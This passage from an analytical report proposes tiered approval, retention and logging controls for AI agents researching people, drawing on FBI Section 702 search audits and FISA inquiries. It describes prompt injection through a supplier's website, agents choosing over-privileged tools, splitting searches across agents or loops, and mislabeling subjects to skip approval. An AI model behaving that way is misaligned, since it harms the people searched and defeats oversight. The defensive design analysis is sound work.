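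The NSA co-wrote this guidance and follows strict rules about Americans in its own databases, but the guidance has no rule for people an agent looks up. Its examples of actions that need human approval are resetting a system, sending data out of a network and deleting critical records. An organization could count harm to a stranger as part of "impact", but the guidance doesn't require this. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) describes ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with rogue agents, which three U.S. agencies added in October 2026.

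### An illustrative scheme

A scheme that also protected the people an agent looks up might have the five tiers below. It is only an illustration, and the time limits are arbitrary. The scheme assumes the agent works for a business, which can appoint reviewers with no stake in the search.

| Tier | What the request must state | Who approves | When approval expires | What the agent may keep | Who may see it | What the log records |
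|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. General public pages | The user's task | Nobody | End of the task | Notes, for 30 days | The user's team | Every search and page address |
| 2. Research on a named person | The person, the question, and why general pages did not answer it | A reviewer outside the user's team | 24 hours | Facts that answer the question, until 90 days after the decision | People making the decision | The same, plus the request and the reviewer's answer |
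| 3. The user's private accounts | The account, correspondents, dates and question | The account holder, then the reviewer | One hour | Relevant passages, for the same period | People making the decision | The same, plus each message opened |
| 4. Purchased or third-party records | The single fact needed, the evidence that makes it matter, and why lower tiers did not supply it | The reviewer | After one purchase | That fact, for the same period | The person responsible for the decision | The same, plus the seller and the data received |
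| 5. Covert or unauthorized access | No purpose is sufficient | Nobody can | Never granted | Nothing | The privacy officer, if something goes wrong | Every blocked attempt |

The table combines two ideas from the intelligence rules. It ranks methods and requires the agent to try the less intrusive ones first, as in the Defense Department's four steps. It also requires more evidence for more intrusive work, as in the FBI's levels of investigation. The agent needs only a sensible question to research a person, but it must point to a specific concern before buying records.

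The covert access tier includes guessing a password and posing as a customer. In intelligence work, a senior official can sometimes approve deception. A business has no such public authority, so the scheme forbids these acts altogether.

The scheme puts permission to see information and permission to pass it on in separate columns because one need not include the other. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) makes this point about documents. The scheme treats information as collected once the harness, the program around the model, passes it to the model, so a developer doesn't have to decide whether the agent "used" a page. Searching old notes for a person's name needs the same approval as searching the web for it.

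Part of the mechanism for moving between tiers already exists. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools. Under MCP's draft authorization rules, a tool can respond to a request by naming the extra access required, which the agent's software can then seek. But the draft advises the software to request its earlier permissions again at the same time so that it doesn't lose them. Permissions therefore tend to accumulate during a task, and a scheme with expiry dates would have to counteract this.

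### Checking a supplier's director

Suppose a furniture maker is about to pay a $200,000 deposit to a small timber supplier. The purchasing manager asks an agent whether the supplier is likely to deliver.

The agent starts with the supplier's website, the trade press and the official company register, which are all general public pages. The register shows that the company is 14 months old and names its only director. The agent may keep the name because it came up during a search about the company.

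A company that young has filed no useful accounts, so the agent asks to research the director. It says it wants to find out whether the director has run other timber companies and whether those companies delivered what customers paid for, and it explains why it could not answer this from the register. A reviewer approves the research for 24 hours and limits it to the director's business history.

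The agent finds that the director's previous company closed while owing money to customers. It also finds a divorce judgment, a photograph of the director's children at a school fair, and a fraud conviction belonging to an older person with the same name. It keeps the record of the closed company and deletes the divorce judgment and the photograph. The conviction is harder to handle because, if the agent deletes all trace of it, next year's check may find it again and attribute it to the director. A short note that the conviction belongs to someone else is probably worth keeping.

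If the search turned up a spouse who owned a rival timber business, the agent would need a new request to research the spouse, because the existing approval covers one person and one question.

Next, the agent asks to search the purchasing mailbox for messages from the director's previous company during its final year. The manager and the reviewer agree. The agent finds two emails about late deliveries, one of which mentions that the director was receiving cancer treatment. The agent keeps the delivery dates and deletes the medical detail. A rule that keeps only relevant information still requires someone to judge what is relevant, and a reviewer could reasonably object to this deletion because the illness might explain the delays and make the director look more reliable.

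The agent still doesn't know whether the previous company's customers got their money back. A commercial data seller offers a report that would answer this, but the report also lists the director's home addresses, relatives and personal loans. In its request, the agent names the one fact it needs and gives the unpaid debts as the reason. If the director had run successful companies for ten years, the agent would have had no grounds to buy the report.

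The reviewer approves, and the harness passes only the repayment record to the model. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) also recommends limiting how much data a tool returns and removing sensitive fields. The furniture maker has still received the rest of the report, so the harness must delete it on arrival.

The agent reports that the previous company repaid about half of what it owed and suggests a smaller deposit. Ninety days after the manager decides, the harness deletes the agent's findings. The log remains, but it contains page addresses and not the pages' text. An auditor can therefore see that the agent opened the divorce judgment but may be unable to tell what the model read there. Keeping the text would help the auditor, but it would also preserve the information that the scheme was meant to delete.

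### How many reviewers the scheme needs

The supplier check went to a reviewer three times. If an operator's agents handled 10,000 such tasks a day and each review took two minutes, the reviews would take 10,000 × 3 × 2 = 60,000 minutes, or 1,000 hours, a day. That would require 167 people if each spent six hours a day reviewing.

| Tasks a day | Reviews per task | Minutes per review | Reviewer-hours a day | Reviewers needed |
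|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 | 2 | 1,000 | 167 |
| 10,000 | 3 | 10 | 5,000 | 834 |
| 10,000 | 3 | 0.5 | 250 | 42 |
| 10,000 | 0.3 | 2 | 100 | 17 |
| 10,000 | 0.3 | 10 | 500 | 84 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.3 | 2 | 10,000 | 1,667 |

An operator with 30,000 reviews a day would exceed the FBI's 2025 total of 7,413 searches in about six hours. Lawyer approval is workable for the FBI partly because it makes so few of these searches.

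A reviewer can read a short request in two minutes, but would probably need longer to open the company register and check whether the agent described it correctly, so the table includes reviews of ten minutes.

Cost matters as well as staffing. If a reviewer costs $40 an hour, three two-minute reviews add $4 to a task. A furniture maker with $200,000 at stake would hardly notice, but few people would pay $4 to look up a neighbor, and a company offering a free assistant could not easily cover the cost itself.

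The cheapest remedy is to have people review fewer requests. A business could approve a category in advance, such as checking every new supplier's director against the official list of disqualified directors. If categories covered 90 percent of requests, 17 reviewers could handle the rest at two minutes per request. As with Britain's category approvals for datasets, the weakness is that no reviewer sees a request that someone wrongly puts in an approved category.

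### The strongest case for copying the intelligence model

Written rules work only if people follow them. An officer with a key to the file room can open any cabinet, even those the rules put off limits, but an AI agent can open a mailbox only if software gives it a credential, the digital equivalent of a key.

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) bases its main argument on the premise that an agent cannot misuse a credential it never receives, however capable it becomes. Organizations have usually given employees access according to their job because nobody could recalculate it for every task. But an agent's task arrives as text, so software can work out the necessary permissions each time.

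In the supplier check, the harness could issue a key that opens only the messages one company sent in a single year and expires after an hour. A human purchasing assistant would probably have access to the whole mailbox for as long as they held the job. The intelligence rules are meant to ensure this kind of narrow access, and software may be able to provide it with less effort than any agency can.

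Software can also make deletion more reliable. The Defense Department's rules depend on someone to evaluate papers or remember to destroy them, while a program can delete a file on schedule. A harness can also end the model's session and start a new one that contains only the facts the agent may keep, whereas an agency can't erase an officer's memory.

A harness can also record each tool call as it happens, so a well-designed log would not depend on self-reporting, whereas the FBI's count of assessment violations partly does.

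These controls need to be outside the model, in a harness that can withhold more powerful tools regardless of what the model would choose. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios, in which six of the agents chose a tool with more access than necessary over 30 percent of the time. An instruction to prefer the least intrusive method would therefore be unreliable by itself.

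Current products are some way from offering such a scheme. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) describes fine-grained permission control as uncommon in practice. Michael and Roesner found that only six of the 21 systems they surveyed clearly let users change or revoke a permission later. They tested Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, in mid-2026 and found no way within the app to withdraw an older session's access to a folder. These look like engineering gaps that developers could close, so they don't count heavily against the idea.

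### Where agents differ from intelligence officers

An agent can open hundreds of pages while a reviewer reads its first request. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents' processes can run faster than people can monitor them. A harness can pause the agent before a search, but a supervisor who reads the log the next morning may find that the agent has finished a thousand more tasks since the search.

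Operators can also run many copies of an agent at once, and an agent can hand work to other agents. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) points out that limiting each agent does not limit the task as a whole. If two agents may each make one purchase, they can make two purchases between them. In the supplier check, one agent could research the director's companies while another researched the family, each within its own approval. Claude Code reviews a delegated task before the second agent starts, checks that agent's actions and reviews its final report. A scheme for protecting the director would also need to count all the searches about one person together.

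Copying a model also spreads its errors. Intelligence officers differ in temperament and judgment, so one may notice what another misses. If a model tends to exaggerate its reasons for a search, every copy will probably do the same.

Officers who break the rules can lose their clearance or their job, and some violations are crimes. The Five Eyes agencies suggest giving AI agents trust scores and lowering them after unusual behavior. A lower score would restrict what an agent can do next, but it would not deter the agent as dismissal deters a person, because an agent has no career to lose. Penalties therefore have to deter the user and the operator. They may be hard to blame if the agent chose the search on its own, so the agencies advise organizations to assign responsibility for errors in advance.

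Outside text poses a danger with no close equivalent in the intelligence collection rules. A newspaper can mislead an officer but can't change the officer's orders. A model receives its instructions and the pages it reads through the same input, so it may mistake text on a page for an instruction. Engineers call this prompt injection. The timber supplier could hide a sentence on its website telling visiting agents to ignore the director's earlier companies, or to include the furniture maker's emails in a contact form.

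Wei and Xiong argue that a system must separate information from authority before the model reads either. Anthropic applies part of this idea in Claude Code by withholding web pages and file contents from the model that reviews the agent's actions. Text on a hostile page then can't reach the reviewer directly, though it can still influence the actions the agent submits for approval.

The last difference is who oversees the operator. The FBI answers to the FISA Court, while the furniture maker would write its own procedures, pay its own reviewers and keep its own logs. Privacy regulators and ordinary courts can intervene, but usually after someone complains, and the director may never learn about the search. A business could hire an outside auditor, but unlike the FBI with the FISA Court, it could dismiss one whose findings it disliked.

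### What the scheme takes for granted

The tiers protect the director only if five premises hold.

1. Someone can rank intrusiveness in advance. The table places the purchasing mailbox above research on a named person, yet the director would probably mind a search of the divorce records more than a search of old business emails. Many privacy researchers judge a flow of information by whether it fits the norms of the setting where people first shared it, an idea they call contextual integrity. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) cautions that those settings and norms may be hard to identify beforehand when an agent works across many services. A fixed ranking would then be wrong in some cases, and a developer would need to know how often.

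2. Every relevant act passes through the permission check. An agent that can run its own commands may reach a database without using the tool that the harness controls. Wei and Xiong cite a 2026 study of 7,973 live remote servers that offered tools through MCP, about 40 percent of which required no authentication. An agent could use such a server without holding any credential that the harness might withhold. A model may also reproduce facts about the director from its training data, which involves no tool call at all.

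3. The approver has accurate information and pays attention. In the supplier check, the agent writes the request, so the reviewer learns about the unpaid debts from the party that wants permission. Attention is a separate difficulty, since users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

4. The logs are complete, and outsiders read them. The Five Eyes agencies note that tools may act beyond the reach of an organization's monitoring, and that agent logs can be so long and repetitive that reviewers struggle to find what matters. They also describe a fictional purchasing agent whose broad access lets an attacker change contracts and approve payments. The agent's identity is genuine, so the log entries look legitimate. Even a complete log would need a reader who knows what the agent was supposed to be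 doing.

5. Many low-tier acts do not add up to a high-tier one. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) argues that permissions that look harmless one at a time can together create a risk that reviewing them separately would miss. The same may be true of facts. An agent could read the supplier's staff page, a running club's results, a planning application and a school newsletter, all as general public pages, and combine them into the director's home address and daily routine without ever asking to research the director.

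## Audit records: which controls reduced improper FBI searches

The FBI has tried approvals, written reasons and logs on its own searches of Section 702 data. An agent scheme would need these controls too, and the FBI's records are evidence of how they work in practice. The FBI added the controls in stages from 2019 to 2024, while auditors kept checking samples of the searches. In October 2025 the DOJ Office of the Inspector General reviewed the results, concentrating on the year that began on April 20, 2024, when Congress tightened the rules in the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act.

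### What a search must satisfy

Each search has to pass a three-part test called the query standard:

- Purpose: the person searching must be trying to retrieve foreign intelligence.
- Justification: they must have specific facts that make it reasonably likely the search will find some.
- Design: they must choose terms that avoid bringing back unnecessary material.

Suppose an analyst learns that a foreign spy called a number in Denver. A search for that number would probably pass. A search for only the owner's surname would probably fail the design requirement if the surname is common. A search for the owner's landlord would fail the justification requirement unless some fact connected the landlord to the spy.

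Some searches also need approval, and the approver depends on the search.

| Search | Who approves it |
|---|---|
| Any U.S. person, including religious organizations and their prominent members | An FBI lawyer |
| A batch query, in which one action runs many search terms under a single justification | An FBI lawyer |
| U.S. elected officials, political appointees, candidates, political organizations, journalists and news organizations | The Deputy Director and a senior FBI lawyer |

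An approval lasts at most 180 days. FBI staff can search for an American without approval if the search might help prevent death or serious injury. Congress also allowed supervisors to approve ordinary searches for Americans, but the FBI had left those decisions to its lawyers at the time of the inspector general's report.

A search for a foreigner must pass the same test, but it needs no written reason and usually no approval. The person searching decides whether to label the subject American or foreign, so an analyst who marks an American as a foreigner, by mistake or on purpose, avoids most of the controls.

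### How the FBI added the controls

In 2018 the FISA Court found that the FBI's procedures, as the bureau carried them out, were inconsistent with both the statute and the Fourth Amendment. One weakness was that the FBI, unlike the CIA and the NSA, did not require staff to write down why they were searching for information about an American.

The first fix, in 2019, hid the content of the results until the searcher gave a reason. The searcher could type one or pick from a menu of common situations, such as "subject of a predicated investigation". Picking from the menu required little thought. Improper searches continued, including a batch query on people arrested during the protests of summer 2020 and another on more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. In September 2021 the court questioned whether the menu produced real statements of fact, and the FBI soon replaced it with a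 blank text box.

The inspector general describes these main changes:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 2019 | Searcher picks or types a reason before seeing content from a search for an American |
| June to August 2021 | Systems leave out Section 702 data unless the searcher chooses to include it |
| June 2021 | Lawyer approves batches of 100 or more searches |
| Fall 2021 | Searcher must type the reason |
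| March 2022 | Deputy Director or a lawyer approves politically or otherwise sensitive searches |
| June 2023 | Escalating penalties for negligent searches |
| September 2023 | Searcher types the reason before searching, and a lawyer approves every batch |
| April 2024 | Lawyer approves every search for an American, and the Justice Department audits all of them |

When staff had to enter a reason only after searching, some found ways to read the results without entering one. Moving the text box for the reason ahead of the search prevented this.

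The penalties increase with each negligence finding within a 24-month period. After the first, the employee loses access to the data until they complete retraining. After the second, a lawyer must also approve all their searches for two weeks to a year. After a third, they can lose access altogether. Cases of suspected recklessness or deliberate misuse go to the FBI's Inspection Division.

### Fewer searches

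FBI searches for Americans fell steeply over the same period. In the table below, the figures through 2024 come from the inspector general's review. The last figure comes from the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), which the board's staff wrote.

| Year ending in November | FBI searches for U.S. persons |
|---|---|
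| 2020 | 852,894 |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 |
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

The 2021 figure is a poor baseline. According to the board's staff, one user ran several huge batch queries that year on potential American victims of a Russian cyber threat to infrastructure, and these made up almost all of the searches in the first half of the year. Much of the drop in 2022 therefore reflects the end of those queries. Even so, the number of searches in 2022 was 86 percent lower than in 2020.

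The change in the default setting probably caused much of that decline. FBI staff often search several databases at once. Under the old setting, these searches included the Section 702 data unless staff excluded it, and many didn't know they were searching it. The FBI had chosen that setting so that nobody would miss a warning of an attack.

The FBI ran 3,171,012 searches for Americans from January through June 2021. Over the next six months, with the new default in place, it ran 223,041, a drop of 93 percent. The two figures add up to more than the annual total, probably because the annual count includes each search term only once. The default doesn't account for the whole drop, because the cyber batches inflated the first figure and lawyers began approving large batches in the same month as the first systems changed. But it did stop searches that nobody meant to run. The FISA Court saw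 no other apparent explanation for a sharp decline over a three-month period, and the inspector general concluded that the change eliminated most accidental violations.

An AI agent could have the same problem. If its "look this up" tool searches the web, the user's mailbox and notes from old tasks together, even a question about a restaurant triggers a search of the user's private email. A developer could make the tool search only the web unless the agent specifically requests the mailbox. The agent might miss a useful email at first, but it could request the mailbox when the web search fails. This control adds little work because nobody has to review the searches it prevents.

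### Better searches

Auditors also found that a growing share of the searches met the query standard.

| Auditor and period | Searches checked | Met the query standard |
|---|---|---|
| FBI, April 2020 to March 2021 | 2,159 | 82% |
| FBI, July 2021 to March 2022 | 558 | 96% |
| Justice Department, April 2024 to April 2025 | 9,089 | 99.3% |

The DOJ Office of the Inspector General also reports a figure of 98.6 percent for the last period, which treats searches as noncompliant if they passed the three-part test but broke another rule, such as the approval requirement. The earlier audits tested only the query standard, so 99.3 percent is the closer comparison.

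Even that comparison is rough, because the audits covered different kinds of searches. The two FBI audits sampled searches for foreigners as well as Americans, and they included data collected under ordinary FISA orders. The last audit covered every Section 702 search the FBI had labeled as a search for an American. Failure rates from small samples can also vary widely. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board staff note that the FBI's overall failure rate was 5.29 percent from December 2023 through May 2024, but would have been 1.61 percent without one analyst's mistakes.

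In the Justice Department's own reviews, the share of searches that failed the test also fell, from about 9.4 percent in 2021 to 3.1 percent in 2022 and less than 1 percent in the year after April 2024. Most of the improvement therefore came before lawyers began approving every search for an American. Typing a reason in the text box may have helped, as the inspector general believes, by making people think about the test before searching. But the new default, the batch approvals and clearer guidance came within months of the text box, and the inspector general did not try to measure how much each change contributed.

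A rough calculation suggests that most of the reduction in improper searches came from the FBI searching less. If the 3.1 percent failure rate applied to all 119,383 searches for Americans in 2022, about 3,700 were improper. At the later rate of 0.75 percent, about 41 of the 5,518 searches in 2024 would have been. The failure rate fell to about a quarter of its earlier level, while the number of searches fell to less than a twentieth. Fewer searches are good for privacy, but whether the reduction is good overall depends on how many of the searches no longer run would have been useful.

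### One approval for many people

Batch queries caused tens of thousands of violations from 2019 through 2021. A single bad decision could affect thousands of people, as in the search on campaign donors. The inspector general reports that since lawyers began approving every batch in September 2023, Justice Department reviewers have found only two searches within batches that failed the query standard.

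At first, requiring lawyers' review seems mainly to have discouraged people from using the batch search tool. The FBI ran 51 batches from March through May 2022 and none from December 2023 through February 2024. But the number of searches run in batches rose from 673 in 2024 to 3,486 in 2025, and violations stayed rare, according to the board's staff. This is fairly good evidence that the review works even when people use the tool more.

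If two telephone numbers in a batch of 50 fail the test, the government counts all 50 searches as violations, according to the board's staff. The old totals may therefore overstate how many people the FBI had no good reason to search for. As large batches disappeared, the violation count would also have fallen faster than the number of bad decisions.

An AI agent can search for 19,000 donors without a batch tool by running 19,000 ordinary searches in a loop. A check that examines one call at a time would treat each search as a small request. To catch this, a developer would have to count how many people the agent has searched for under the same reason and require a new approval above some number. The FBI first required approval for batches of 100 or more searches, and later for batches of any size.

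### The 127 failures

Of the 9,089 searches for Americans that the Justice Department audited, 127 broke the rules. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General describes those 127 in enough detail to sort them by what went wrong.

| Problem | Searches |
|---|---|
| Mistyped search term | 37 |
| Search broader than approved, usually because the searcher left out a limit such as a type of case | 13 |
| Too few facts to justify the search | 18 |
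| No valid approval from a lawyer | 49 |
| Inadequate written reason in an emergency | 3 |
| Search on a news organization or journalist without the Deputy Director's approval | 7 |

The first three rows cover the 68 searches that failed the query standard. The inspector general separately mentions two searches with expired approvals, which appear to be among the 49.

The 18 searches with too few supporting facts, about one in every 500 searches, are the closest measure of bad judgment. In most of them, the FBI could not adequately connect the telephone number or other search term to the person under investigation, or that person to a foreign power.

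A mistyped telephone number can belong to a stranger, whose messages the analyst may then read. In most of the 68 cases, the searcher ran a different search from the one the lawyer had approved. FBI and Justice Department staff suggested building the approval form into the search system, but the system is too old to accommodate it. An agent's harness could avoid this kind of error by carrying out the approved request itself, without having the model rewrite it.

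Of the 49 searches without valid approval, 23 took place in the first two months after Congress introduced the requirement, when some staff were presumably still learning it. The search system prompts for the approver's name and the date, but the person searching enters both. A harness could instead block the search until it receives approval from the reviewer.

One FBI employee ran all seven of the media searches. The employee correctly marked them on the approval form as needing the Deputy Director's permission, but the lawyer who read the form approved them without pointing out the missing step. The employee then ran them without marking them as sensitive in the search system. The form wasn't connected to the software, so the correct entry had no effect.

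### Searches with the wrong label

The Justice Department audits every search that the FBI labels as a search for an American, but only occasionally checks searches labeled as foreign. In 2021 its reviewers found more than 60,000 mislabeled searches, over 90 percent of which involved Americans whom FBI staff had not marked as American.

Mislabeling searches for Americans as "foreign" had become much less common by 2024. The reviewers checked 498 randomly chosen "foreign" searches from across the FBI and 10,667 more from 18 field offices and one headquarters division. They found 66, or 0.6 percent, that were really searches for Americans. One employee using outdated guidance accounted for 37 of them.

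If that rate held generally, 100,000 searches labeled as foreign would include about 600 for Americans, most of them without a lawyer's approval. The 98.6 percent figure leaves these out because it covers only searches by people who followed the first rule and said they were searching for an American.

Most wrong labels seem to be honest mistakes, but the FBI found that one employee had deliberately marked an American as a foreigner to see the results without writing a reason. The search would have met the query standard. An agent could do something similar without intending to deceive, if it learned that describing a person as a company let it finish tasks sooner. The harness should therefore check the label where it can. The FBI has developed a training tool that recognizes likely American telephone numbers and addresses and asks the user to confirm the label.

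### The filter that nobody counted as a search

The untracked filtering tool in the FBI's main search system was called the participants filter. Suppose an analyst searched for a foreign arms dealer's email address and got 3,000 messages. The filter would list everyone who had corresponded with the dealer. The analyst could then choose a name, such as that of a lawyer in Chicago, and see only the messages involving that person.

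The filter had been in the system since 2014, according to the board's staff. Justice Department lawyers noticed it during a visit to a field office in August 2024 and concluded in February 2025 that each use was a separate search. Because the FBI had never treated it that way, the system had not required approvals or reasons and had kept no record of how often anyone used the filter. The FBI switched it off, changed it to record each use and show the usual prompts, and later switched it back on.

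The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board staff consider the past risk to privacy minimal, because the filter almost always showed messages the first search had already returned. The analyst in the example could have opened the Chicago lawyer's messages without the filter. Justice Department lawyers similarly thought that most uses of the filter would have met the query standard if the first search did.

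That argument is convincing when the first search returns 20 messages, but weaker when it returns 3,000, because few analysts would read them all and the filter picks out one American's correspondence in seconds. The rules on searching for Americans exist because this kind of selection intrudes on people even when the government already holds the messages.

The Brennan Center, a legal institute that campaigns for surveillance reform, is much harsher. Its *FISA Section 702* (2026) calls the filter a systemic violation and argues that the 2024 search count is incomplete and that nobody can take the reported improvement in compliance at face value.

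The count is certainly incomplete, but staff used the filter throughout the decline, so the earlier counts would also be too low. The filter could explain the downward trend only if staff used it more as ordinary searches became more burdensome. They had a reason to do so, but without records nobody can tell whether they did.

The filter problem is even harder with AI agents. Once a harness has passed 3,000 emails to a model, the model can pick out everything about one person without calling any tool, and a log would show only that the agent opened the mailbox. Rules that apply only to a tool called "search" would miss this, and would also miss tools called "sort", "summarize" or "find similar". It is safer to limit what reaches the model and to treat any function that selects information about a named person as a search, whatever the developer calls it.

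### The secret ruling of March 2026

The FISA Court addressed filters again in a March 2026 opinion. The government has not released the opinion, so the public knows about it through press reports. Citing The New York Times and The Washington Post, the Brennan Center says that the FBI had been using another filtering tool without following the 2024 rules, apparently with the Justice Department's approval. The NSA and the CIA reportedly used similar tools.

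VPNLab.io's *Senators* (2026), which summarizes a report in WIRED, says the court objected to filters that let analysts pull out Americans' messages without the required approvals, written reasons or records. The court renewed the program anyway. If these accounts are right, the FBI's search total for 2025 is too low, and the lesson of the participants filter was not applied to a very similar tool.

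The accounts don't establish how often analysts used the tools, whether the searches would have passed the query standard, or why the Justice Department thought the tools were acceptable. The department's lawyers may have had a reasonable argument that the court rejected, or they may have allowed what they had prohibited a year earlier.

*Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (Baratta, 2026) reported that the deadline for releasing the FISA Court opinion passed in September. Senators Ron Wyden and Adam Schiff then asked the Director of National Intelligence and the Attorney General to explain the delay by November 6. *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* (Laperruque, 2026) argues that the administration is breaking the law to hide its misconduct. The privacy group EPIC sued on November 24 to obtain the opinion.

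### Whether a judge should approve each search

The Brennan Center concludes that the FBI and the Justice Department cannot police themselves. It wants Congress to require a warrant or an individual FISA Court order before agents read Americans' messages from the Section 702 collection. But the oversight board's staff conclude that the 2024 reforms appear to be working, though they acknowledge it is too soon to evaluate them fully.

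The staff have the better evidence on searches that the FBI recorded, because each one now gets three reviews and the failures are few and mostly clerical. The Brennan Center has the stronger case on searches that the FBI did not record. The participants filter went unnoticed for a decade, and the same kind of problem has reportedly recurred. A high compliance rate among recorded searches does not show that unrecorded searches complied.

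A judge would be more independent than an FBI lawyer, and the workload might be manageable at around 20 searches for Americans a day. But many of these searches are not based on suspicion. In the 2021 cyber batches, the FBI was looking for potential victims, and the government could not have shown probable cause that a hacked water company was a foreign agent. A warrant rule would need an exception for victims, or a way to get their consent in time to help them.

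A warrant requirement would have the same definition problem. If it applied to "queries", an agency could still use a filter that it did not regard as a query. The Brennan Center's proposal avoids some of this difficulty because it covers reading Americans' messages as well as searching for them. A rule worded this way would suit an AI agent better than a list of restricted tools.

The board's staff defend the program's value partly by noting that information from Section 702 appeared in 63 percent of articles in the President's Daily Brief in 2025. This is good evidence that surveillance of foreigners is useful, but it is little help in judging FBI searches for Americans, which cover data from only about 3 percent of the targets. The staff also say that these searches helped stop several threats to life and infrastructure, but the public version of their report includes little evidence of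 how much the searches contributed.

Congress had still not renewed the law by late November 2026, five months after it lapsed. Sledge reports that the leading Democrats on the two intelligence committees, Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, wanted to renew it before the new Congress arrived. Wyden opposed renewal without major reforms, which could include a warrant requirement. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that supporters hoped to attach an extension to the annual defense bill.

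### The searches that people avoid

Some FBI and Justice Department staff worry that the controls now discourage searches the FBI should run. They told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that the forms take time and that repeated questions from different auditors cause "audit fatigue". Colleagues feared punishment for honest mistakes and called the consequences "FISA jail". Many searches also find nothing, so an employee may decide that running one is not worth the effort.

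This evidence is mostly secondhand. None of the interviewees who run searches said they were reluctant to do so, though they might have found it awkward to admit this to an inspector general. Neither the FBI nor the Justice Department has systematically studied why searches declined. The witnesses did not identify an attack or a spy that the FBI missed because of the decline.

Penalties are rare. Of more than 800 cases that the FBI decided between June 2023 and November 2024, six ended in a finding of negligence, and the bureau referred one employee for investigation of suspected reckless or intentional misconduct. But some employees waited months for a decision, and the FBI can suspend their access in the meantime, so the wait may worry them more than the likely result. The FBI has since created a faster process for people who made a few typing errors.

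Requiring approval can also reassure the staff who run searches. One mid-sized field office has required written reasons and a lawyer's approval for all Section 702 searches since June 2023, even searches about foreigners. Its staff said they liked having "top cover", and its lawyers did not find the work excessive.

The 2025 figures suggest that staff have not simply given up searching. Searches involving politicians, journalists and religious groups, which have some of the strictest approval rules, rose from 227 to 839. The FBI attributed the increase to operational needs and greater familiarity with the rules. But part of the overall rise may come from prosecutors' duty to find evidence for court cases, one of the few permitted reasons to search only for evidence of a crime. The FBI ran 1,081 such searches using Americans' details in 2025, compared with 114 searches of this type in total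 the year before.

A more troubling possibility is that people switch methods. Justice Department officials told the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board staff that they had heard of FBI employees reading through Section 702 data by hand instead of searching it. This is slower and could expose far more Americans' messages than a narrow search. An AI agent might do the same if it needed approval to search a mailbox for one name but not to open the whole mailbox. Permission for a broad action should therefore never be easier to get than permission for a narrower one.

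### Fewer people to check

Several of the bodies that produce and examine the audit results weakened while the results were improving. The FBI created an Office of Internal Auditing in 2020 after years of violations. When the inspector general reviewed the office, the unit that audits these searches had three FBI employees, three contractors and more than a dozen vacancies. A government hiring freeze in January 2025 stopped several candidates from joining. That spring the FBI told staff it would move the office into its Inspection Division and abolish the director's post, and the director resigned. The outside auditors' contract was due to end in 2026.

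The board's staff say that the office kept the same function and the same number of auditors, seven, after the move. But the office was already understaffed. The Justice Department's lawyers do most of the auditing, and the legal requirement that they audit every search was due to end by April 20, 2026. The inspector general urged them to continue even if the requirement ended, and the FBI said it would keep working with them to review all searches for Americans.

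The oversight board approved its staff's study in December 2024, but it lost its quorum before the report came out and never voted on the findings. A full board might have disagreed about the participants filter or the need for warrants.

The inspector general also had trouble learning how often the Deputy Director refuses a search. Paul Abbate, who held the post until January 2025, said he had turned down several requests, either because of how they would look or because the FBI could get the information less intrusively. The FBI could not supply an example because it keeps records only of requests that the Deputy Director approves.

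The inspector general recommended recording refusals too, and suggested a spreadsheet would be enough. The FBI declined, saying this would take resources without protecting anyone's privacy. But an auditor who sees only approvals cannot tell a careful approver from one who signs everything. An agent's harness could record refusals with almost no overhead.

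## Court rulings and inquiries: how approved collection went wrong

The FBI's search audits mostly counted mistakes by staff working under known rules. Court rulings and official inquiries have exposed deeper failures. In some, an approver relied on a misleading request or officials reinterpreted a rule. In others, data spread beyond the systems that should have deleted it. Six cases, five American and one British, are documented well enough to compare with what an AI agent might do.

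### The Carter Page applications

In October 2016 the FISA Court allowed the FBI to wiretap Carter Page, who had advised Donald Trump's presidential campaign. The court renewed its approval three times, so the surveillance lasted most of a year. The government had to show probable cause that Page was an agent of a foreign power. FBI rules known as the Woods Procedures also required agents to keep documents supporting every factual statement in the application. The FBI adopted these rules in 2001 after mistakes in several counterterrorism applications, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Watchdog finds new problems with FBI wiretap applications* (2020).

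The investigators started with less intrusive methods, as the rules require. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Four FISA Applications* (2019) describes how they searched databases and public sources, then had informants record conversations with Page. In August 2016 government lawyers thought there was too little evidence for a wiretap. On September 19 the investigators received reports from Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer whom the FBI used as a source, and immediately revived the application. The court approved the wiretap a month later.

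One of the Justice Department's most senior officials approved each application, but investigators had not told those officials about significant information that undercut the case. For example, the first application omitted that Page had earlier told another U.S. agency about his contacts with Russian intelligence officers. The inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions, according to WABE's *Justice Department IG Finds Widespread Problems With FBI’s FISA Applications*. One was a statement that overstated Steele's credentials. The inspector general, quoted in emptywheel's *The Two New Material Errors Are the News from the IG Report*, explains that the agents should have had the FBI employee who handled Steele approve the statement, but didn't.

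The inspector general examined more than a million documents and interviewed more than 100 witnesses to reach these findings, while an official deciding whether to approve an application has little information beyond the application itself.

The inspector general then checked 29 other applications. The FBI couldn't find the supporting file for four of them, and the other 25 all appeared to contain errors or poorly supported facts. The government eventually told the FISA Court about 209 errors in the 29 applications and considered four of the errors material. According to Lawfare, the mistakes were mostly technical and none affected the outcome of an application. That is fairly reassuring about the statements the agents made, but the Woods Procedures check each statement against a document, so they are poorly suited to finding omissions.

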